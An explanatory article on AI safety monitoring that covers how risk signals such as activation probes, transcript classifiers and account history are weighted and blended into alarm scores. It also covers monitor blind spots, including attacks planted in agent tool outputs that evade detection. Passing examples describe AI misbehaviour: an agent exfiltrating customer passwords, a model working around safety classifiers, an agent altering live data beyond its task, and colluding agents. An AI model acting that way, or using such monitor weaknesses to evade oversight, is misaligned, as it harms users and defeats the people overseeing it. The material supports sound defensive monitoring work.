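# Learned aggregators and hand-tuned blends for combining risk signals in AI monitoring

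## Signals, scores and alarms in AI monitoring

AI monitoring means checking what a deployed AI model does, while it works or soon afterwards, for signs of harm. Companies that run large language models look for people who use a model for something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, and for models that take harmful actions nobody requested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats both as ways a highly capable model could cause damage. A monitored session may be a conversation, where a person and a model exchange messages, or an agent session, where the model works through a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and calling other software.

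A monitor computes several numerical indicators of risk, called signals, for each session. No signal is accurate enough to rely on alone, so a rule called an aggregator combines them into a single risk score, and a score above a set threshold raises an alarm. The simplest aggregators multiply each signal by a weight and add up the results. There is a good deal of mathematics on the practical question of how to choose the weights and whether to change them while the monitor is in use.

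### Kinds of signal

The signals that take the least extra computation come from inside the model. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). An activation probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that developers train to predict from the activations whether a session is harmful. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give an illustrative figure of 0.1% extra computation for a probe, compared with about 25% for a separate classifier a quarter the size of the model (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

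Probes can be fragile, though. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing kinds of probe, trained on short prompts, failed on long ones. Their best probes, however, spotted requests for help with cyberattacks as well as language-model classifiers that need far more compute. A probe also works for only one model, because activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one.

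Other signals come from the transcript. A fine-tuned classifier gives a probability that the text is harmful, and a general-purpose language model can do a similar job from written instructions. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 language models that scored sessions of coding agents from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm). These monitors cost much more to run than probes, so companies often run them on only part of the traffic. Kramár and colleagues passed a prompt to a language model only when the probe's score fell in an uncertain middle range, about 8% of the time. The probe and language model together made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars were wide. An aggregator may therefore have to work without some signals for most sessions.

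Harm can also build up over a session without any one message looking bad. To catch this, a monitor can score each message and use the average, peak or upward trend of the scores as a signal for the whole session. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that secretly cooperate, describes such a monitor. It scores every message from every agent, then combines the scores over time and across agents into one risk value for the group.

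Account history adds information that no single transcript contains. Cloudflare's *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics* describes a signal that compares the cost of each session with the same account's previous 30 days. The company treats a session as a strong candidate for anomalous behaviour if it costs more than twice the account's 95th percentile, the level that 95% of its sessions stay below. A $50 session stands out for an agent that always spends $5, while a jump of $500 may be ordinary for a heavy user. A count of the account's earlier warnings is a simpler signal based on history. Account history can also affect how much context a monitor gets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's monitors take in more context for users it considers high-risk.

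### One session, from signals to label

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in some billing software, and the agent also copies a file of customer passwords to an outside server. A probe puts the probability of harm at 0.8, a transcript classifier puts it at 0.6, and the account has two earlier warnings. Before combining these numbers, the monitor converts the two probabilities to logits. The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds it expresses:

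logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, which gives a logit of 1.39, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.41. A probability of 0.5 gives a logit of zero, and lower probabilities give negative logits. The logit scale spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. For example, 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same as probabilities, but their odds differ about tenfold and their logits are 4.6 and 6.9. This suits monitoring, where the task is to pick a few very suspicious sessions out of many mildly suspicious ones.

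Say that engineers have chosen weights of 0.5 for the probe, 0.4 for the classifier and 0.3 for each earlier warning. The risk score is then

0.5 × 1.39 + 0.4 × 0.41 + 0.3 × 2 ≈ 1.46

If the threshold is 1.2, the monitor raises an alarm. Real systems work similarly. For example, Anthropic's production safeguards include a blend of a probe and a classifier. Standard deviations can also serve as a common scale, in place of logits. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* measures each probe score in standard deviations from the average harmless message, so a score of 3 is three standard deviations above that average.

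The effect of an alarm depends on the product. OpenAI has a monitor that can automatically pause or end a conversation when it detects severe misbehaviour by the model. For suspected misuse, an account that reaches a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person. In the example, a reviewer reads the transcript, sees the copied passwords and judges the session harmful. That judgement is the session's label. A monitor can use labels that arrive during deployment as feedback to learn from, but normally only the sessions it flagged are labelled.

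### Error rates when harm is rare

A hypothetical service handles 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which 20 are harmful, and its reviewers can read 200. Harm can be this rare in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with one of its models would violate the company's harassment policy. Anthropic reported that its internal monitoring found the model Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and committing similar breaches in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Turns and completions are smaller units than sessions, so these rates are only a rough guide to how many sessions are harmful.

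Suppose the monitor sends its 200 highest-scoring sessions to the reviewers, and 15 of them turn out to be harmful.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Benign | 185 | 99,795 | 99,980 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful sessions that raise an alarm, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of benign sessions that raise one, here 185 out of 99,980, or about 0.185%. Even with this low false alarm rate, only 15 of the 200 alarms (7.5%) are real, because benign sessions outnumber harmful ones by about 5,000 to 1.

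In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a lot is at stake. At a 1% false alarm rate, their best probe detected 43% of such conversations and the best language model detected 55%. In the invented service, a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day, five times what the reviewers can read, and a monitor with 43% detection would catch eight or nine of the 20 harmful sessions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a system that flagged only 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, which would come to 50 alarms a day here.

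An alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per session. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an agent session offers many chances for a false alarm. If a monitor checks ten steps in a benign session, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To keep the false-alarm rate for whole sessions at 0.185%, a monitor that checked ten steps would need a rate of about 0.0185% per step.

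Operators can always catch more harm by lowering the threshold, but this also causes more false alarms. To improve one rate without worsening the other, they need a score that better separates harmful sessions from benign ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an example. The company launched its model Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. It accepted many false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic. It later rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it. In testing, diversions to the less capable model fell by about 85%, and the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research questions with both good and bad uses.

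A better aggregator could bring the same sort of gain using signals the operator already has. In the invented service, suppose a new set of weights caught 18 harmful sessions with the same 200 reviews. Missed cases would fall from five to two, while the false alarm rate would fall only from 0.185% to 0.182%. When two aggregators use equal review effort, they differ almost entirely in their detection rates.

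### Ranking and calibration

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. If two harmful sessions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful session scores higher in five of the six harmful-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

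AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of harmful and benign sessions, but an operator who can review only 200 sessions cares only about the top of the ranking. If a monitor ranks all 20 harmful sessions above 99% of the benign ones and below the remaining 1%, its AUROC is 0.99. But that 1% is about 1,000 benign sessions, which fill all 200 review slots, so the monitor catches none of the harmful ones.

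A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many of the cases it should detect. Gao tested a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957, and it detected only 64% of positive cases at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. In a test where attackers planted instructions in the text that an agent's tools returned, another monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. The second sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false alarm rates, and used a version that gives more weight to rates between 0.1% and 10%.

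AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration concerns their size: a monitor is calibrated if, among all the sessions to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% really are harmful. A monitor can rank well and be badly calibrated. One common reason is that developers train on far more harmful examples than live traffic contains. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, for instance, trained on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. A classifier that is perfectly calibrated on such data and outputs 0.8 is expressing odds of 4 to 1. In the invented service, the odds before looking at any signal are 20 to 99,980 instead of even. If harmful and benign sessions otherwise resemble the training examples, the correct odds are

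4 × (20 / 99,980) ≈ 0.0008

or about 1 in 1,250. On the logit scale this correction subtracts the same 8.5 from every score. The ranking stays as it was, and an operator can simply move the threshold.

Errors that differ from one signal to another are harder to deal with. Apollo Research describes an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests, but also ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. The reference severity was 8 out of 10, while the language models gave scores from 2 to 7. An alarm threshold of 7 would catch this session with some of the models and miss it with others. The reference score is only a careful estimate, because it came from a more elaborate process also built on language models.

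Scale matters when a monitor adds signals together. If one signal ranges from −1 to 1 and another from −10 to 10, equal weights give the second nearly all the influence. McKenzie and colleagues took the unweighted average of a probe's score and a language model's score, and noted that this assumes the scores are on comparable scales. They also reported that their probe was imperfectly calibrated. Choosing weights therefore means both deciding how much to trust each signal and correcting for its scale.

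### Three ways to set the weights

The plain average is a hand-tuned blend because people chose its weights, one half each, and the weights do not change in use. Engineers can also fit an aggregator to labelled cases before deployment and then freeze it. Gao did this with monitors that combined activations with information visible in the text, fitting the weights and setting the thresholds on cases kept apart from the test cases. On one dataset, at the threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, the text signals alone detected 38% of positive cases, the probe alone 50% and the fitted combination 64%. That analysis was retrospective, since Gao had already seen earlier results on the same benchmark. In the test with planted instructions, Gao fixed the weights and thresholds before seeing any test results. The combination did not help there, detecting one of the 38 cases while the probe alone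 detected two.

An online aggregator keeps adjusting its weights during deployment. Each time a reviewer labels a session, the algorithm compares the label with what the signals indicated and updates the weights. If the probe keeps giving high scores to sessions that reviewers find harmless, its weight falls.

A learned aggregator can be frozen so that it never changes in use, although people sometimes use "learned" and "online" as if they meant the same thing. Learned aggregators can also be simple. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can fit the weights in a sum of the form 0.5 × probe + 0.4 × classifier + 0.3 × warnings. The result is still a fixed blend, and nobody could tell from the formula whether an engineer or an algorithm had picked the numbers. Other learned aggregators are not weighted sums. A decision tree, for example, might count a high probe score only if the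 account is new.

An operator with a given set of signals and 200 reviews a day has to choose among these methods based on how much harm each one catches with those reviews and whether it can be relied on to keep doing so.

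## Fixed weighted blends and why they are hard to beat

The risk score of 1.46 in the billing example came from a weighted sum. With signals *s*₁ to *s*ₖ and a weight for each, the score is

score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

A signal's weight is the amount the score rises when that signal rises by one unit, whatever the values of the other signals. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight and the threshold by ten leaves the same sessions above the threshold. Engineers often choose weights that add up to 1, which makes the score a weighted average.

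Probability theory gives a reason to add logits in particular. If the signals are independent of one another among harmful sessions and also among benign ones, each signal multiplies the odds of harm by its own factor, which is the same as adding to the logarithm of the odds. Similar reasoning gives the best weights for signals that only vote "harmful" or "benign". *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) explains that the most accurate way to combine independent voters is to weight each one by the logit of its chance of being right. A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better voter outweighs five of the worse ones.

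### Putting signals on one scale

Weights like these reflect how much each signal is trusted only if the signals share a scale. Otherwise the signal with the widest range dominates, even at equal weights. Multiplying a signal by a constant has the same effect as multiplying its weight by that constant, so an engineer who ignores scale changes the effective weights unintentionally.

The two standard corrections are min–max scaling and z-scores. Min–max scaling subtracts a signal's lowest value and divides by its range, so that every value falls between 0 and 1. A z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. *Face Recognition using 3D Facial Shape and Color Map Information* (2011) notes that z-scores are usually preferable, because the lowest and highest values depend on which extreme cases are in the sample. If one account out of 100,000 has 50 earlier warnings, min–max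 scaling gives an account with two warnings a score of 0.04, almost the same as an account with none. If the mean is 0.05 warnings and the standard deviation is 0.3, the z-score for two warnings is 6.5.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that puts three signals on a scale from 0 to 1 before blending them for a whole conversation. The first measures how far the conversation has drifted from the user's stated purpose. It runs from 0 to 2, so the monitor halves it. The second measures how much sensitive information the model has revealed and already runs from 0 to 1. The third, the speed at which the model's refusals are declining, can be any number, so the monitor converts it with the function 1/(1 + e^(−κ*s*)), where *s* is the signal. The constant κ controls how steeply the result responds to the signal, so it is in effect one more hand-set weight.

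Signals with the same units can also be on different scales, like the severity scores Apollo Research collected from different language models. For one minor lapse with a reference severity of 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a 1 and GPT-5.4 Nano gave an 8.

A fixed blend also needs fixed scaling. If an operator recalculates the means and standard deviations every week, the influence of each signal changes even though the listed weights stay the same.

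### Adding signals or taking the highest

Instead of adding signals, a monitor can use an "any signal fires" rule, which raises an alarm when any signal crosses its own threshold. Once the signals are on a common scale, this is equivalent to comparing the largest signal with a single threshold. But every extra signal adds false alarms, just as every extra step does in a monitor that checks a session step by step. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 0.185% with three independent signals, each signal could have a rate of only about 0.062%.

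There is a softer version of the rule, called noisy-OR, in which several weak signals can add up to an alarm. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of computer security alerts, uses it to keep a running risk *r* for each user or device. A signal with strength *w*, between 0 and 1, changes the risk to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

If the risk starts at zero, signals with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 raise it to 0.5 and then to 0.7, which is the alert level. The system assigns lower strengths to rules that fire often, and the risk halves every six hours. One variant lets severe signals raise an alarm directly and accumulates risk gradually only for suspicious behaviour.

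Whether adding signals or taking their maximum catches more harm depends on how harm shows up in them. Suppose a monitor has two independent, normally distributed signals, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a false alarm rate of 0.185%. If harmful sessions raise both signals, by averages of 2 and 1.5 standard deviations, the plain sum catches about 33% of them and the maximum about 18%. If each harmful session instead raises only one signal, by an average of 4 standard deviations, the sum catches about 47% and the maximum about 81%. Adding combines moderate evidence from several signals well, but when only one signal responds, it mixes in noise from the rest.

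Studies of other recognition tasks have found both patterns. In *Combining multiple matchers for fingerprint verification* (2022), the maximum beat the sum for every combination of matching programs. With one set of three programs, the error rate was 0.83% for the maximum and 1.52% for the sum. *Query Adaptive Late Fusion for Image Retrieval* (2018) describes the sum as the best of the common rules at filtering out false positives, although it is sensitive to differences in scale. Filtering out false positives is a monitor's main task when benign sessions outnumber harmful ones by 5,000 to 1.

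### The blend in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, published in January 2026, is a fixed blend that the company tested on production traffic. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange while the model is writing its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the exchange. The final score is then

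0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Because the classifier runs on so little traffic, the system needs about an eighth of the computation of the team's previous two-stage design, which had no probe. If the probe scores an exchange too low, the classifier never runs on it, so the blend cannot correct the mistake.

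In the experiments behind the design, the team blended several pairs of classifiers. For each pair, they chose the weight that let the fewest attacks through in a test set drawn from about 7,000 exchanges collected from people trying to break the safeguards. To compare the blends fairly, they adjusted each one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Choosing weights on the test set makes the results look somewhat too good, but this can hardly matter for the blend of probe and classifier, because equal weights, which require no search, did almost as well. Cunningham and colleagues do not separately explain how they chose 0.55 and 0.45 for the production system, which uses a newer probe.

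The blend of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Blending that classifier with a smaller one helped only modestly, even though running two classifiers takes more compute. The probe probably helps more because it makes different mistakes from the Haiku-based classifier. On attack attempts, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with that classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's scores did. The probe and the classifiers learned from the same kind of training data, but the probe reads the guarded model's activations instead of the text.

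Apollo Research found a similar pattern when it averaged the severity scores of different language models. Errors were strongly correlated among models from some companies, reaching 0.78 among Anthropic's and 0.76 between two of OpenAI's. The best groups of two or three models all combined models from different companies. The best average of three models was off by 0.82 points on the ten-point scale, compared with 0.90 for the best single model. Apollo used the same sessions to pick the groups and to score them, so 0.82 is optimistic. Averaging several runs of one model helped less, because repeated runs share the same bias.

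Attackers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the Constitutional Classifiers++ production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight. The previous two-stage design had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, or 0.009 per thousand, and the new one had 0.005 per thousand. This is weak evidence of improvement, because attackers would find one vulnerability or none about half the time in 198,000 attempts even if the new system were exactly as vulnerable as the old one. The new system also refused slightly more production traffic (0.050% compared with 0.036%) and differed from the old one in other ways besides its blend. The offline comparison, which held refusals constant, is therefore better evidence that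 blending itself helps.

### Why the exact weights matter so little

Equal weights did well in that comparison because performance changes very little near the best weights. To see why, take two signals that each have a standard deviation of 1 among harmful sessions and among benign ones, and that are independent within each group. On average, the first signal is *d*₁ higher in harmful sessions and the second is *d*₂ higher. The blend's average is then *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ higher in harmful sessions, and its standard deviation is √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²). Dividing one by the other gives the separation, which is the gap between harmful and benign sessions in standard deviations:

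separation = (*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂) / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²)

The separation is largest when the weights are proportional to *d*₁ and *d*₂, where it equals √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²). If *d*₁ is 2 and *d*₂ is 1.5, the best weights are 0.57 and 0.43, which give a separation of 2.50, compared with 2.47 for equal weights. With bell-shaped scores and a false alarm rate of 0.185%, the best weights would catch about 6.9 of the 20 harmful sessions each day and equal weights about 6.7, a difference of roughly one session every five days.

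The geometry explains why the loss is so small. If the weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) and the gaps (*d*₁, *d*₂) are drawn as arrows, a blend keeps a share of the best separation equal to the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine stays close to 1 for small angles, so equal weights, which are 8 degrees off here, lose only 1%. Any weight between 0.50 and 0.64 on the first signal comes within about 1% of the best result, a pattern called a flat optimum or flat maximum.

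The optimum is flat only near the best weights, and equal weights can be a long way from them. The table shows three cases.

| Gaps *d*₁ and *d*₂ | Correlation | First signal alone | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.47 | 2.50 |
| 2 and 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.77 | 2.06 |
| 2 and 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.00 | 1.84 | 2.01 |

When the second signal is weak, with a gap of 0.5, equal weights do worse than the first signal alone, and the monitor would catch about 2.6 harmful sessions a day instead of 3.7. For independent signals, an equal blend beats the better signal only if the weaker signal's gap is at least about 41% (√2 − 1) as large. On 130 agent episodes in May 2026, a monitor that read an agent's written reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.998 alone but 0.988 in a fixed blend with a much weaker monitor of the agent's actions. A drop that small is uncertain with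 so few episodes.

Abramowitz and Mattei give an example with five independent voters, three of them right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. With equal weights, the group is right 82% of the time, less often than its best member. The best weights raise this to 90% by letting the best voter decide every case. But the weights do not have to be precise. Abramowitz and Mattei also tried weights from a judge who is right only 60% of the time and estimates each voter's accuracy by how often the voter and judge agree. This judge underrates every voter but still gives the best one about four times the weight of the weakest ones, and the group is right 89.8% of the time.

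Correlation between signals causes a different problem. If the signals have correlation ρ within each group, the best weights are proportional to

*d*₁ − ρ*d*₂ and *d*₂ − ρ*d*₁

With gaps of 2 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8, these come to 0.8 and −0.1. The second signal gets a slightly negative weight, even though it is a good signal by itself. The first signal already captures most of what it detects, so its main remaining use is to estimate the noise they share, which the blend then subtracts. This raises the separation only from 2.00 to 2.01, and few operators would want a monitor whose risk score falls when its classifier's score rises for so small a gain. Leaving the second signal out is simpler and still gives better separation than equal weights, which give 1.84.

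### Equal weights in psychology

Psychologists were studying the flat optimum decades before anyone monitored language models. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared "proper" linear models, which use statistics to find the best weights, with "improper" ones, whose weights are chosen by intuition, set at random or made equal (unit weighting). The table gives correlations between predictions and actual outcomes from several of the studies Dawes reviewed. The regression weights were fitted statistically and tested on cases not used to fit them.

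| What was predicted | Cases and predictors | Expert or student judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

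The random weights varied in size but always had the right sign, so that a better test score, for instance, counted in a student's favour. Even these did better than the judges. Equal weights did better still, and they beat regression in both student studies. Regression clearly beat equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 cases per predictor. Dawes estimated that fitted weights start to beat equal ones at 15 to 20 cases per predictor, which for three signals would be only 45 to 60 labelled sessions. But Dawes was not writing about outcomes as rare as one in 5,000, where a random sample of 60 sessions would almost certainly contain no harmful ones.

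Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, gives a short mathematical argument for why equal weights do so well. If the signals are standardised and no weight is negative, the correlation between the weighted score and the equal-weights score has a lower bound. This bound is the lowest of the signals' average correlations with the full set, where each average includes the signal's correlation of 1 with itself. For three signals that all have correlations of 0.9 with one another, the bound is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.93. The choice of weights can therefore change the score less when the signals are more strongly correlated.

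This guarantee is weaker for a monitor than it sounds, because the operator acts only on the highest scores. If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.95, their lists of the top 200 sessions out of 100,000 share only about 120 sessions. Most of the differences will be among benign sessions, but a high correlation over all traffic does not prove that two blends catch the same harmful sessions.

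Dawes's results also depend on people choosing relevant predictors and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome. The predictors need to be standardised, since Dawes considered equal weights on incomparable scales "nonsensical". A higher value of each predictor must also predict more of the outcome, whatever the values of the others. Probe scores probably meet this last condition, but a count of deleted files may not, since mass deletion is alarming on a company's live database and routine in a temporary test folder. Even plausible signals on a common scale can perform poorly when combined. The hand-set weights in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* gave an AUROC of only 0.523 on the project's own benchmark.

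### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists found the same result when combining forecasts of quantities such as economic growth. In 1969 Bates and Granger showed how to calculate the best weights from the sizes and correlations of forecasters' errors, but in practice plain averages repeatedly did as well or better. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) credits Stock and Watson with naming this pattern in 2004.

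The leading explanation is that forecasters don't know the best weights and have to estimate them from limited data. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, supported this with simulations and a reanalysis of an earlier study by Stock and Watson. Estimated weights can perform worse than equal weights, even though the true best weights never do. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues showed in *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016) that estimating the weights can also make a combination biased when every forecast in it is unbiased.

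Errors in estimating the weights can cancel the benefit of weighting only if the best possible weights improve little on a plain average. Elliott (2011) calculated the size of that improvement in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*. A plain average is optimal when the sum of a forecast's error variance and its covariances with the other forecasts' errors is the same for every forecast. Elliott then considered forecasts with equally large errors, no negative correlations and no negative weights. In the worst case, the plain average of three forecasts has a mean squared error 11% above the best possible, and the average of four is 25% above. This happens when the best choice is to average two unrelated forecasts and ignore the rest.

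Estimating the weights for *m* forecasts from *T* past outcomes adds an error of roughly (*m* − 1)/*T*. For three forecasts and 18 outcomes, that is 2/18, or 11%, which cancels even the largest possible gain. Elliott also compared estimated weights with the plain average on real forecasts of US economic growth, using 9,015 groups of three forecasters. The weights were estimated from the first two-thirds of each group's record and tested on the last third. The plain average had the smaller error in 64% of the groups.

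Some of the apparent success of averaging may come from weak statistical tests. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two sets of weights have to be surprisingly different before the usual tests can detect a difference between their forecasts, because random variation in the forecasts hides it. A study that finds "no significant difference" between equal and fitted weights may have too little data.

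Qian and colleagues warn against assuming that the plain average is always safe. Many studies combine only forecasts that experts have already screened, which removes the bad ones. In their counterexample, they average a forecast based on the correct model with one that always predicts the long-run average. If the predictable and unpredictable parts of the outcome have equal variance, the combined forecast's mean squared error is 25% higher than that of the good forecast alone. More data does not fix this, because the weights stay equal. They also suspect publication bias, since researchers have little reason to emphasise cases in which the plain average does badly.

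The signals in an AI monitor have usually been screened less than professional forecasts. Forecasters predict the same number in the same units, and Elliott suggests that poor forecasters tend to drop out of surveys. A monitor may combine a strong probe with an untested warning count, or with two classifiers that make nearly identical mistakes.

Elliott proposed a compromise that uses past data to choose which forecasts to average, then weights the chosen ones equally. With three forecasts there are only four averages to compare, one of all three and one of each pair. In the tests on economic growth, this approach had the largest error of the three methods in 12% of the groups, compared with 29% for the plain average and 59% for fully estimated weights. An operator with few labelled sessions could likewise use the labels to choose which of a monitor's signals to blend, then weight those equally.

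## What an aggregator fitted to labelled cases can add

With enough labelled cases, an operator can use a statistical method to fit the weights on the signals, or to replace the weighted sum with a more flexible formula. The gain is limited because no aggregator can use information that its signals do not contain.

### The best possible ranking

Neyman and Pearson worked out that limit in 1933 using the likelihood ratio. For any pattern of signals, this ratio is the share of harmful sessions that show the pattern divided by the share of benign sessions that show it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states their result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, for rules that must keep the false alarm rate under a cap. Among these, the rule with the highest detection rate raises an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio passes a threshold. Each benign session flagged counts toward the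 cap, so the operator should flag the patterns that catch the most harmful sessions per benign one.

Suppose that in the invented service a probe fires on 80% of harmful sessions and 1% of benign ones, a likelihood ratio of 80. A classifier fires on 70% and 0.5%, a ratio of 140. If the two are independent among harmful sessions and among benign ones, then a session on which both fire has odds of harm of

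80 × 140 × (20 / 99,980) ≈ 2.24

or a probability of about 69%. Now suppose the second signal is only a copy of the probe and fires on exactly the same sessions. Its alarm adds nothing, the ratio stays at 80, and the probability is about 1.6%. An engineer who took the copy for independent evidence would multiply by 80 twice and get 56%.

Most pairs of signals fall between these extremes. Suppose the probe and the classifier both react to harmless coursework on computer security, so that 90% of the classifier's false alarms occur in sessions where the probe also gives one. The two signals remain independent among harmful sessions. The table shows the daily numbers.

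| Signals that fire | Harmful | Benign, if independent | Chance of harm | Benign, if false alarms overlap | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 11.2 | 5 | 69% | 450 | 2.4% |
| Classifier only | 2.8 | 495 | 0.56% | 50 | 5.3% |
| Probe only | 4.8 | 995 | 0.48% | 550 | 0.87% |
| Neither | 1.2 | 98,485 | 0.001% | 98,930 | 0.001% |

When the false alarms overlap, the classifier firing alone is stronger evidence than both signals firing, because coursework usually sets off both. If the operator does the 200 daily reviews in order of likelihood ratio, they catch about 12.2 harmful sessions a day when the signals are independent and 6.4 when their false alarms overlap. If they always start with the sessions that set off both signals, they catch only 4.9 in the overlapping case.

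No weighted sum can reproduce the whole ranking in the overlapping case, because a probe alarm would have to lower the score when the classifier has fired and raise it when the classifier has not. A small negative weight on the probe would get the top 200 right, but it would rank sessions with only a probe alarm below sessions with no alarm.

An aggregator therefore has to estimate how the signals depend on each other, and for a pair like this most of the uncertainty is about benign sessions. Given the two detection rates, both signals must fire on between 50% and 70% of harmful sessions. The share of benign sessions on which both fire could be between zero and 0.5%, and it differs 90-fold between the two cases above. Since almost all traffic is benign, an operator can estimate that share without labels by counting how often both signals fire. The count would be about 16 sessions a day in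 one case and 461 in the other.

*Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* builds on likelihood ratios to decide which monitors to run and when to intervene.

### Fitting a weighted sum

Counting works for two yes-or-no signals because they have only four patterns. Ten such signals have 1,024 patterns, and most real signals are continuous scores, so a learning method has to start from an assumed formula for the combined score and fit it to the labelled cases.

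The formula can produce any score that always rises with the likelihood ratio, since such a score is as good as the ratio itself, as *Know When to Abstain* (2025) points out. *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* (2024) adds that training a classifier with the usual loss function, cross-entropy, amounts to approximating such a score. If the classifier gives a session probability *p* of being harmful, the loss is −ln(*p*) when the session is harmful and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is benign. For a harmful session, the loss is 0.11 if *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 if *p* is 0.1.

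Logistic regression applies this loss to a weighted sum:

logit(*p*) = *b* + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

The algorithm picks the constant *b* and the weights that minimize the total loss over the labelled cases. With enough data, the weights for the independent probe and classifier would be about 5.98 and 6.14. Each is the logit of the signal's detection rate minus the logit of its false alarm rate. If one signal is a copy of the other, their two weights add up to what a single copy would get, so logistic regression does not count the evidence twice.

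Fitting a model to the outputs of other models is called stacking. *Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features* (2026), a study of traffic accidents, trained six models to predict crashes and then fed their probabilities to a seventh, the meta-learner. The meta-learner should be trained on predictions for cases that the earlier models did not train on. Otherwise it will give too much weight to whichever model has best memorised its training data.

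*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows when a weighted sum is enough to combine yes-or-no votes from several judges. Its model includes only pairwise interactions between judges. If the votes depend on each other in the same way whatever the true answer, the best rule is still a weighted sum, with weights that account for the dependence. If the dependence changes with the true answer, as in the coursework example, the best rule also needs a term for each pair of judges. In an extreme case, every judge votes yes half the time whatever the true answer, but the judges tend to agree with each other only when the answer is yes. A single vote then carries no information about the answer, but with enough judges, the amount of agreement identifies it almost perfectly.

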